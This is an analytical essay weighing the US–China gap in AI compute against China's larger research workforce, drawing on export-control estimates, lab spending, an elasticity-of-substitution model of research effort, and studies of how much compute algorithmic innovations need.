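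How long a merger takes may matter as much as its final effect. Suppose reorganization halved the leading lab's speed for six months and then made it 1.6 times as fast as before. The merged project would need 11 months from the start of the merger to catch up with where the lab would have been on its own, longer than the three to eight months by which China currently trails. A merger that began only when the pause did could therefore slow the catch-up phase, and most of its benefit would come in the solo phase, when having several labs try different ideas would also be most useful.

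Parrack replies to the worry about pooling by pointing to how much compute the United States would have left. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China put half of its compute into research, an American lab could match it with 0.5 units, leaving 8.5 for running AI systems across the economy and the military. China would have 0.5 left for those uses, a 17-to-one American advantage. This is a good argument for slowing down, because a slowed American lab could still match the Chinese project. It is a weaker argument for a full pause, because American labs couldn't respond with their own frontier research without ending the pause.

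The government could get some of the benefit of a merger by giving two or three labs most of the chips and requiring them to share the results of failed experiments. The labs would keep their staff, owners and leaders. Each would have less compute than a single merged project, but China would keep some competition and avoid most of the disruption.

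## How short of compute are Chinese researchers?

The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as a leading Chinese one. The gap between labs matters more for research, because researchers can only run experiments on chips available to their own lab. The gap in compute for experiments is probably wider than that, since labs tend to put training runs and paying users first.

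### Country against country

Parrack's estimate of nine to one, from October 2026, is at the high end. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a lower ratio of about seven to one, based on customs records. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The writer Dan Wang also puts the ratio at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026.

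Earlier estimates of China's share were lower still. The AI Futures Project put the US share of advanced AI chips in 2024 at 75% and China's at 15%. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the shares at 77% and 12%.

| Estimate | Date | US share | China's share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| RAND | May 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6.4 to 1 |
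| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | not given | not given | about 9 to 1 |

The ratio rises down the table, but the methods differ, so the rise alone doesn't prove that the gap has widened. Ownership data are better evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that this share had fallen over time. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71%, or 14 times as much.

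The 5% leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Adding them would raise China's share to about 7.5% and lower the ratio to between nine and ten to one. But the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the ratio could be as high as 12 to one or as low as six to one. Uncertainty about smuggling could therefore explain the whole difference between the 2026 estimates.

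Smuggling almost certainly happens on a large scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

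Chinese companies also rent restricted chips abroad. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Counts by location or owner don't include these chips in China's total, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its smuggling estimate too. Chinese researchers therefore have more compute than the national figures show, though it is unclear how much more.

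Some of this access may already be shrinking. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a new Commerce Department rule in November 2026 and a wider effort by the government and American AI companies to stop practices that Chinese developers had long relied on. The estimates in the table describe the situation before these changes.

### Lab against lab

National totals include many chips that frontier researchers can't use because cloud companies rent them to other businesses. Rival labs also don't share their chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had only about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, and that OpenAI had 5–10%. Chinese compute is more concentrated, so the compute gap between the leading American and Chinese labs is smaller than the gap between the two countries.

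The ratio of 3.5 to one probably fits a large company such as Alibaba or ByteDance better than a startup. The AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had five to ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, a gap at least as wide as the one between the United States and China at the time.

Spending also suggests that the gap in buying new chips may be wider than 3.5 to one, even for China's largest companies. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Tencent and Alibaba together invested about 120 billion yuan ($17 billion) in AI in one recent quarter. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a year. The average is about $8 billion a quarter for each Chinese company and $41 billion for each American one, or five to one. The same money also buys less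 compute in China, where the AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that export controls had made it about 60% more expensive. These budgets pay for cloud services as well as research, so they are only a rough guide to how much compute the labs have.

Chinese startups are short of money as well as chips. 虎嗅网 puts the combined annual revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings blames both export controls and limited capital for the startups' shortage of compute. During a pause, the Chinese government could quickly give a lab more money but would find it much harder to supply chips the country didn't have.

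The national gap still affects research in some ways. RAND argues that abundant compute lets the United States support several leading companies and try more approaches. Ideas also leak quickly between labs, so each American lab benefits from the others' experiments. And the largest Chinese sites may be too small for the largest jobs. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

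### Why experiments suffer first

A lab that runs short of chips can serve fewer users, shrink its final training run or do fewer experiments. Users who get slow answers may switch to a competitor, which would reduce the lab's revenue, and a smaller final run usually produces a weaker model. Nobody outside the lab notices a cancelled experiment, at least until rivals have better methods.

Final training runs have also been growing. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese models began to pass a trillion parameters in the second quarter of 2026, that Kimi K3 then reached about three trillion, and that ByteDance wants to reach five to ten trillion. Larger runs leave less compute for experiments unless a lab's supply of chips grows as fast.

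An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an American lab has 700,000 chips, a Chinese lab has 200,000, and each employs 1,000 researchers. The American lab uses half its chips to serve users, a fifth for final training and the rest for experiments. The Chinese lab could divide its chips in the same proportions, or it might choose to do a final training run half as large as the American one.

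| | American lab | Chinese lab, same proportions | Chinese lab, larger final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 700,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Serving users | 350,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Final training | 140,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Experiments | 210,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Experiment chips per researcher | 210 | 60 | 30 |

With the larger final run, a gap of 3.5 to one in total chips becomes seven to one in chips for experiments. If testing an idea takes 100 chips for a week, the American researcher can test about two ideas a week, while the Chinese researcher needs more than three weeks for one. Large tests are even harder to fit in, since a test on 10,000 chips would use 5% of the American lab's experimental compute but a third of the Chinese lab's.

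The gap per person also depends on how many researchers share the chips. If the Chinese lab in the last column had 300 researchers instead of 1,000, each would have 100 chips, almost half as many as a researcher at the American lab. But the Chinese lab would still have only a seventh of the American lab's compute for experiments, so it could test far fewer ideas.

Actual company spending suggests a similar gap. In early 2025, Zhipu was spending roughly $400,000 a year per employee on computing services for research. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. If its average employee costs $500,000 a year (a guess, and probably a low one), it spends $3 million a year on compute per employee. If half of that goes to research, OpenAI spends nearly four times as much on research compute per employee as Zhipu did.

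The compute gap is wider per researcher than in total because China has more elite researchers. With about 10,400 NeurIPS authors in China and 8,800 in the United States, a compute gap of nine to one becomes nearly 11 to one per author. This is a crude measure, because many of those authors work at universities and can't use most of the chips in their country. China also seems to lose some researchers because of the shortage. Wang writes that access to much more compute is one reason Chinese researchers go to American labs.

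Chinese labs have some ways to keep chips available for experiments. When they release a model's weights, other companies can serve it on their own chips. In a pause, a lab could also move chips from serving users to experiments. If the lab in the table's last column stopped serving users, it could have 130,000 chips for experiments instead of 30,000, provided the extra chips were suitable for training. It would lose most of its income, so it would probably need support from the government or a rich parent company.

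### What Chinese lab leaders say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," as quoted by the think tank IFP.

Two years later, DeepSeek was raising a lot of money. According to widely circulated notes from an investor meeting, which 虎嗅网 reported in August 2026, Liang said he would like to spend it all within half a year. He apparently meant about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) from DeepSeek's first outside funding round and perhaps a similar amount from a second. The notes are secondhand, but DeepSeek and Zhipu are both building gigawatt-scale data centres. These plans suggest that a Chinese lab with enough money can still get more compute, even if export controls limit its quantity and quality.

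In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Qwen's technical work, told a conference in Beijing that meeting delivery demands took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI devoted a massive amount of compute to next-generation research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%.

Anthropic reports similar comments from unnamed executives. One, at a large Chinese cloud company, called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

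These executives have reasons to emphasize chips. A lack of chips is a more flattering explanation for falling behind than a lack of skill, and it supports requests for investors' money and looser American rules. IFP and Anthropic, which repeat the quotations, both want tighter export controls, so they have reason to choose statements suggesting that the controls work.

On the other hand, Chinese officials and state media tend to describe the controls as futile, which makes it somewhat awkward for executives to say that they work. The companies' actions are also better evidence than their statements. They rent restricted chips in other countries, and according to American government and media reports that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. They wouldn't go to this trouble unless they badly wanted more compute. But they also pay very high salaries to keep their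 best researchers, so their behaviour doesn't show that compute is the only thing they lack.

### Anthropic's case that compute is the limit

Anthropic's May 2026 paper makes the most explicit case that compute is what limits Chinese labs. It says they have "world-class talent", cheap energy and plenty of data, but lack the domestic compute to keep up and the capital to pay for it. According to the paper, they have stayed close by smuggling chips, using foreign data centres and distilling American models.

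The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States closes these routes and its models lead China's by 12 to 24 months. In the second, the routes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Because China's researchers are equally talented in both, the difference comes from access to chips and American models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with cheaper Chinese models, and the policies it recommends would make it harder for Chinese developers to train good models or learn from Anthropic's. Its praise for Chinese talent also suits its case, because the US government can restrict chips much more easily than it can make Chinese researchers less able. The argument may still be right, but Anthropic's interest in it is a reason to check the reasoning.

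Anthropic says that talent, data and better algorithms are irrelevant if compute is insufficient. This makes compute necessary, but it doesn't show that compute is the binding limit. Researchers are necessary too, since chips are useless without people who can train models on them. Anthropic would need evidence that Chinese labs would gain more from 10% more chips than from 10% more good researchers. The lab leaders' statements suggest they would, but these are opinions from people with something to gain.

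The two scenarios also describe a race in which American labs keep advancing. In a pause, American labs' chips would not affect how fast China could move with the compute it had, unless those labs started advancing again. A compute shortage that keeps China 12 to 24 months behind during a race might only delay it in catching up during a pause.

### Has scarcity made Chinese labs more efficient?

The main reply to Anthropic is that scarcity has pushed Chinese labs to use compute more efficiently. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US federal agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models to narrow the gap, but that analysts think efficiency also helped. Examples include DeepSeek's work on attention and Moonshot's gains from K2 to K3.

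Anthropic answers that efficient methods multiply compute but don't replace it. If a new method doubles what a lab can do with each chip, a lab with 200,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 200,000, and one with 700,000 gains another 700,000. The ratio stays at 3.5 to one if both use the method. American labs can use published Chinese methods while keeping their own best ones secret, so Chinese labs would have to stay well ahead of American labs' private methods to close the gap through efficiency. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese labs were behind in early 2025, because comparisons of DeepSeek's R1 with Western models of about the same date suggested that the Western models performed better for their price.

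Scarcity may still have changed what Chinese researchers work on. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a change after October 2022, when the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six kinds of research: compressing models, adapting them by changing few parameters, running them cheaply, training them with less compute, saving memory, and running them on phones and other small devices. For each topic and quarter they calculated:

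change in gap = (China − US) now − (China − US) in the third quarter of 2022

The China and US figures are counts of authors' contributions to papers on the topic. Jin and colleagues found that the gap moved in China's favour after the controls, as we would expect if the reply is right.

But the calculation uses raw counts, so it can't separate a change of emphasis from general growth. Suppose China and the United States each start with 1,000 contributions, 100 of them on efficiency. China's total then grows to 3,000 and the US total to 1,500, with efficiency still at 10% in both. The gap in efficiency contributions rises from zero to 150 (300 against 150), even though neither country's priorities have changed. Chinese AI research did grow quickly in this period. To test for a shift in emphasis, Jin and colleagues would need to compare each topic's share of each country's AI research.

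The timing also makes the effect of the October 2022 controls hard to isolate. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after them, and researchers everywhere turned to large language models, which take a lot of compute to run and adapt. Comparing China with the United States removes the effect of this boom only if it would have affected both countries equally without the controls. Jin and colleagues describe the link with the controls as an association.

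They also studied how often developers copied open language-model code on GitHub in the weeks around four American policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among developers they associated with China and by 0.012 among those they associated with the United States. But they inferred region from the time of day and counted all activity up to and including hour 17 as Chinese, so the Chinese group probably includes many people in Europe and other parts of Asia. Copying a project also takes only seconds, so these figures are better evidence of interest in open models than of better ways to train them.

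Even if researchers have shifted topics, the shift might not help much at the frontier. For example, a method for running a small model on a phone saves no compute in a trillion-parameter training run. Only some of the six kinds of research, mainly those that save memory and compute during training, would directly let a lab do larger runs or more experiments. A count of papers also doesn't show whether the new methods worked.

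The technical record is stronger evidence that Chinese labs can save compute, whether or not scarcity was the cause. Those savings would matter more in a pause than in a race. A method that American labs already use doesn't help China overtake them while they keep advancing. If American labs had stopped, any method that doubled what Chinese chips could do would help China advance, even if every American lab already had it.

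## Can more researchers make up for less compute?

More researchers can probably make up for some of a compute shortage, but nobody has a good measurement of how much. The only statistical estimates come from four labs and range from easy substitution to almost no substitution. A reasonable guess is that a Chinese lab with twice the researchers of an American rival, but less than a third of its compute, would have between half and nine-tenths of the rival's research capacity.

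### A formula for research effort

A lab that is short of chips can use more researchers to get more from each experiment. They can look for bugs before a run starts, test ideas on smaller models, stop failing runs early and think harder about what to try next. But some ideas need a large-scale test, and a lab without enough chips can't run one however many researchers it has.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turn this trade-off into a formula. The rate at which a lab's algorithms improve is:

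rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is the lab's research effort, which combines its compute and its people:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Quality of the lab's current algorithms |
| K | Research compute |
| L | Research labour |
| γ | Weight on compute, between 0 and 1 |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between compute and labour |
| λ | How well effort adds up: 1 if twice the effort gives twice the progress, less if people get in each other's way |
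| φ | Above 1 if good ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, below 1 if they get harder |
| θ | A constant for overall productivity |

If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lab with enough researchers can manage with little compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much adding more of the other helps. In the bakery with only one oven, σ between bakers and ovens is close to zero. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

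### Two estimates that disagree

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what labs bought. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A lab that can easily replace people with chips should have responded by using far more compute per person, while a lab that can't should have changed the mix very little. If labs keep their costs as low as possible, the formula implies:

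ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is a researcher's pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. Plotting the left side against ln(w/r) gives a line whose slope is σ.

The data are 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one lab in one year. Eleven are for DeepMind, and those for DeepSeek, the only Chinese lab, start in 2023. The estimated slope was 2.58, so a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6% more compute per person. That would make people and compute strong substitutes.

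Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version. As frontier models grow, a useful experiment may have to grow too, so they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford:

E = x × K/T

T is the lab's training compute, and x is how many times smaller than full size a test can be while still being informative enough. If a test at a thousandth of full size is enough, x is 1,000. If research compute and frontier models both grow tenfold, the lab can run no more of these experiments than before. Compute got cheaper over the decade, but models grew so fast that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero would mean that people and experiments are almost perfect complements.

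Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences on pay and compute | 2.77 | 0.13 |

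They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the last column but not of the middle one, where compute prices are calculated differently and researchers and compute appear to be weak complements instead of substitutes. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't rule out complements either.

The data on research compute are the weakest. The labs don't publish how much they use, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

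The second version controls for training compute. If research compute is always a third of training compute, this control also removes all the variation in research compute, leaving only the number of staff to explain. The −0.10 therefore measures only how headcounts changed with relative prices.

The first estimate, 2.58, is too high if labs would have bought many of their chips even at constant prices. Compute per person and the relative price of labour both rose for most of the decade, but labs also bought chips because they had learned that larger models worked better. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and the formula treats every researcher as equally good. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge most of these limitations and don't say which version is right.

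Newer work hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says only that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which still lists the split of labs' research spending between people, data and compute as one of the biggest unknowns.

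### What the elasticities would mean for a Chinese lab

Suppose a Chinese lab has twice as many researchers as its American rival and 1/3.5 of the compute, which is roughly the compute gap between the two countries' leading labs. The rival has 1 unit of each input, and the two inputs have equal weight (γ = 0.5). If the elasticity σ is 1, the Chinese lab's research effort is √(2 × 1/3.5), or 0.76 of its rival's. The table also shows results for the two published estimates of σ and for a σ of 0.5. The last two columns show how much the Chinese lab would gain by doubling either its researchers or its compute.

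| Elasticity | Research effort (rival = 1) | Gain from twice the researchers | Gain from twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.99 | 1.74 times | 1.21 times |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.07 times | 1.78 times |
| Near 0 | 0.29 | None | 2 times |

At an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, the Chinese lab nearly matches its rival. Researchers would limit its progress more than chips, even though it has twice as many researchers as the rival and is short of chips. When people can do most of what chips do, the lab gets most of its results from people, so 10% more researchers would help it more than 10% more chips. At the other extreme, where researchers can't replace chips at all, the lab's research effort equals its share of compute, and the extra researchers add nothing.

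With an elasticity of 0.5, more researchers would help a little, but even an unlimited number would leave the lab at 0.57 of its rival's effort. Any elasticity below 1 implies such a ceiling, though it may be too high to matter. With an elasticity of 0.89, it is about 90 times the rival's effort. Whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements therefore matters a great deal if the supply of researchers is practically unlimited. It matters much less for a lab with twice the staff, which would reach 0.88 of its rival's effort with an elasticity of 1.49 and 0.71 with 0.89.

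The example is generous to China in two ways. Among authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, China's numerical advantage was only about 1.2 to 1. If the labs' researchers were in that ratio, the Chinese lab's effort would be 0.67 at an elasticity of 2.58 and 0.58 at an elasticity of 1.

Equal weights may also undervalue compute. In this formula, a lab that spends efficiently divides its money between the inputs in proportion to their weights. OpenAI spends about six times as much on compute as on labour, and if half of that compute goes to research, compute should get three-quarters of the weight. A Chinese lab with twice the researchers would then reach 0.60 or 0.46 instead of 0.99 or 0.76. At an elasticity near zero, neither change makes a difference, because the lab's compute alone determines the result.

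Diminishing returns to effort help whichever lab is behind, because a gap in effort produces a smaller gap in speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling a lab's effort makes its progress only about 1.4 times as fast. A lab with 0.76 of its rival's effort would then advance at 87% of its rival's speed, and one with 0.29 at 53%.

### Does a talent advantage "barely register"?

The AI Futures Project argues that more research talent can't make up for China's having less compute. It accepts for the sake of argument that China might eventually have two to four times as much research talent as the United States. It then points to a scenario in which AI systems as productive as the best human researchers increase the supply of talent 1,000-fold while compute stays constant. Even then, progress would be only 25 times as fast. On that scale, it says, China's advantage "barely even registers".

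The numbers don't support this conclusion by themselves. If every doubling of talent speeds research up by the same percentage, 1,000 times the talent gives 25 times the speed when:

speed = talent^0.47

Twice the talent would then make research 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent 1.9 times as fast. These gains are much smaller than the 25-fold speed-up from a thousandfold increase in talent, but a fourfold talent advantage would be enough to cancel out the 1.9-fold speed-up that Parrack attributes to a rival's 3.5-fold lead in compute.

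Parrack's estimate is rough. Whitfill and Wu's formula gives the same result for 3.5 times as much of both inputs if λ is about 0.5. This fits Parrack's reasoning, in which more compute allows more AI researchers as well as more experiments. If compute increased without extra researchers, research would be only 1.4 times as fast, assuming the same λ, equal weights and an elasticity of 1. The American advantage from compute alone may therefore be smaller than 1.9.

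The 25-fold figure comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, who built it up in steps:

| Change | Effect on speed | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times | Informal polls, adjusted by judgement |
| 30 times as many researchers | 3 times | Brainstorming about what the extra people could do |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times | A survey of eight people, scaled down |
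| AI copies vary less than people do | About half | A guess |
| All together | 26 times | Combination of the above |

The first step depends on how much a shortage of compute slows people down. Someone who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median estimate was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier researchers probably need more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives an overall speedup of about seven times.

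Their 90% range for the total is 8 to 139. Even if the total were 8, two to four times the talent would give 1.2 to 1.5 times the speed under the same constant rule. Another of their methods gave 417, which they rejected as too high. A third started from a survey of five current and former employees of frontier companies, whose answers to a similar question ranged from 1.5 to 20. The pair say in a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and they have since published a new model.

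The claim might still be right if China's only advantage were having more researchers. In the table's closest match, the second row, 30 times as many researchers make progress three times as fast. If each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor, twice as many would make it 1.25 times as fast, and four times as many about 1.6 times as fast. Those gains would probably be larger today, because the row describes a lab where compute is already extremely scarce relative to labour.

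Compute could also have a much larger weight than labour. The AI Futures Project cites OpenAI's spending as evidence that the company values compute more. If compute has three-quarters of the weight, σ is 1 and λ is 0.5, doubling talent would make research only 9% faster and quadrupling it 19% faster. But spending may understate how much researchers contribute. A lab that has to raise everyone's pay to attract one more star will stop hiring while its last hire still contributes more than their salary.

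A third possibility is that research speed depends heavily on researchers' judgement and hardly at all on their number. The AI systems in the scenario would speed up research because they are fast and skilled, and adding ordinary researchers wouldn't give a country the same benefit. A compute bottleneck that tightens gradually as talent grows wouldn't support the claim, because the first doublings of talent would then help most, and twice the talent would give more than 1.4 times the speed.

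The quality of researchers may matter more than the number of researchers or chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with 3.25 times coming from better choices of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that research with a tenth of the compute would go 40% as fast, which implies that a 3.5-fold compute advantage would make research only about 1.6 times faster. The sample is tiny, and no lab could hire only people as good as its best. But if the answers are roughly right, a modest difference in how well researchers choose experiments could outweigh the compute gap between leading labs.

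### What researchers said they lacked in 2022

A much larger survey found that most AI researchers were more concerned about talent than compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that the survey received 410 complete and 123 partial responses from researchers in the United States, almost all in mid-2022.

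| Question | Talent | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% |
| First thing they would spend more on if their budget doubled | 52% | About 20% |

The respondents also said they rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of researchers than for lack of compute. Still, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven the field's progress over the previous decade, the highest figure for any factor. Only 40% strongly agreed that it would do so over the next decade, while 53% strongly agreed that better algorithms would.

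These answers describe AI research before ChatGPT, and two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia, so probably few were training frontier models. The respondents who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough of it, and were more likely to have changed their plans because of a shortage. A frontier lab in China is much more like these heavy users than like a typical university department.

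People may also stop noticing a shortage once they have adapted to it. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Of all respondents, 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Researchers can find useful work that needs few chips, but this helps a country with many researchers and few chips only if such work also improves frontier models.

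### Lost scientists and bombed laboratories

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) directly compares the effects of losing people and losing equipment. It uses two shocks to German science, the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and the Allied bombing of research facilities. Like the sudden deaths of star biologists, these shocks had little to do with how well the research was going.

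Losing 10% of a department's scientists reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output normally varied), compared with 0.05 for losing 10% of its facilities to bombing. Only the loss of scientists had a lasting effect. Losing star scientists did the most damage, because stars attract other good scientists.

This supports the view that a few outstanding people can matter more than equipment, but it is hard to apply to AI. Much of the science of the time needed less equipment than frontier AI does, and theorists could keep working in another building. Germany could also rebuild its laboratories, which may be why the effect of the bombing faded. China can't quickly replace advanced chips that other countries refuse to sell it, but its universities produce more AI researchers every year. So researchers, who were hard to replace in Germany, may be easier for China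 to replace than chips.

Waldinger also measured the effect of departments losing scientists, including their best. A lab that already has its top researchers would probably gain much less from each of a hundred new hires than those departments lost with each scientist.

### How much compute do new methods need?

Whether more researchers can make up for less compute depends on how large the useful experiments are. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated how much computation and hardware were used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

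About half of the innovations would have been possible if each project had been limited to either the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. The transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 running at full theoretical speed could do in roughly 11 hours.

A quarter of the innovations used almost no computation. They were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers didn't need a training run to show that a model would learn as well. Some still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, which spreads the data structures used to train a model across chips, needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

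Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough hardware for this kind of work. Leading Chinese labs have far more than eight H100s. If most useful ideas need so little compute, a lab with many good researchers should be able to find them.

But Barnett's figures understate the computation behind an innovation, because they leave out failed attempts and often the larger tests that show whether an idea still works in a big model. If a lab tried ten ideas for each success, using a similar amount of computation on each, the true total would be ten times the published figure. Among innovations that used significant computation, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. A leading Chinese lab could supply that many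 for one project, but it would have to ration chips among many projects.

Barnett also gives every innovation the same weight. A lab could discover half of them and still miss most of the benefit if the valuable ones needed more compute than it had. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) found that a few innovations account for most of the benefit and that their value depends on scale.

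Gundlach and colleagues measured an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. An earlier estimate put the total gain in language models between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000. They trained small models with and without various innovations and could account for a gain of less than 10. Adding other innovations from published work brought the total to less than 100.

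Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, its advantage grew from 7.9 to 29 times as they raised the performance both had to reach. They then extrapolated to the amount of compute that notable models used in 2023:

| Innovation | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352 times |
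| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | About 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88% of the total when gains are measured on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. A lab limited to small models would get little of this benefit. The lab might also never discover such an innovation, because it would look ordinary in a small test.

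The study extrapolates very far. Its largest transformer had 29 million parameters, while frontier models today have more than a trillion. Small errors in the measured trend could change the totals a lot, though the two main innovations kept their majority share when the trend was varied by 25%. It also stops in 2023, before the recent advances in reinforcement learning.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on two models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

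| Method | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (attention heads share keys and values) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalization (keeps values inside the model in a steady range) | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode where each token stands) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two plus FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

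A researcher who tried sparse attention only on the smaller model would have concluded that it nearly doubled the compute needed for training. Yet variants of it are now central to DeepSeek's models. Sanderson and colleagues classify the first two methods as dependent on compute and the rest as independent of it, but their results only partly support this. The methods they call independent lost much of their advantage in the larger model, and the dependent ones never outperformed the baseline. Because the study tested only two small models, its results can't establish what would happen in models a thousand times larger.

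Scale dependence supports the low estimate of the elasticity because it means researchers need large experiments to recognize some of the best ideas. But smaller experiments can sometimes reveal ideas that bring large gains at scale. The transformer was already much better than its predecessors in its inventors' modest tests, even though most of its advantage came later.

The effect of having less compute also depends on the size of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year when compute grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with 1/3.5 of its rival's compute would get a gain about 1.5 times smaller, which is still more than 200 when the rival's gain is 352. Scale-dependent methods put university groups at a large disadvantage, but a leading Chinese lab can use nearly all of these methods and test most of them at a fairly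 large size.

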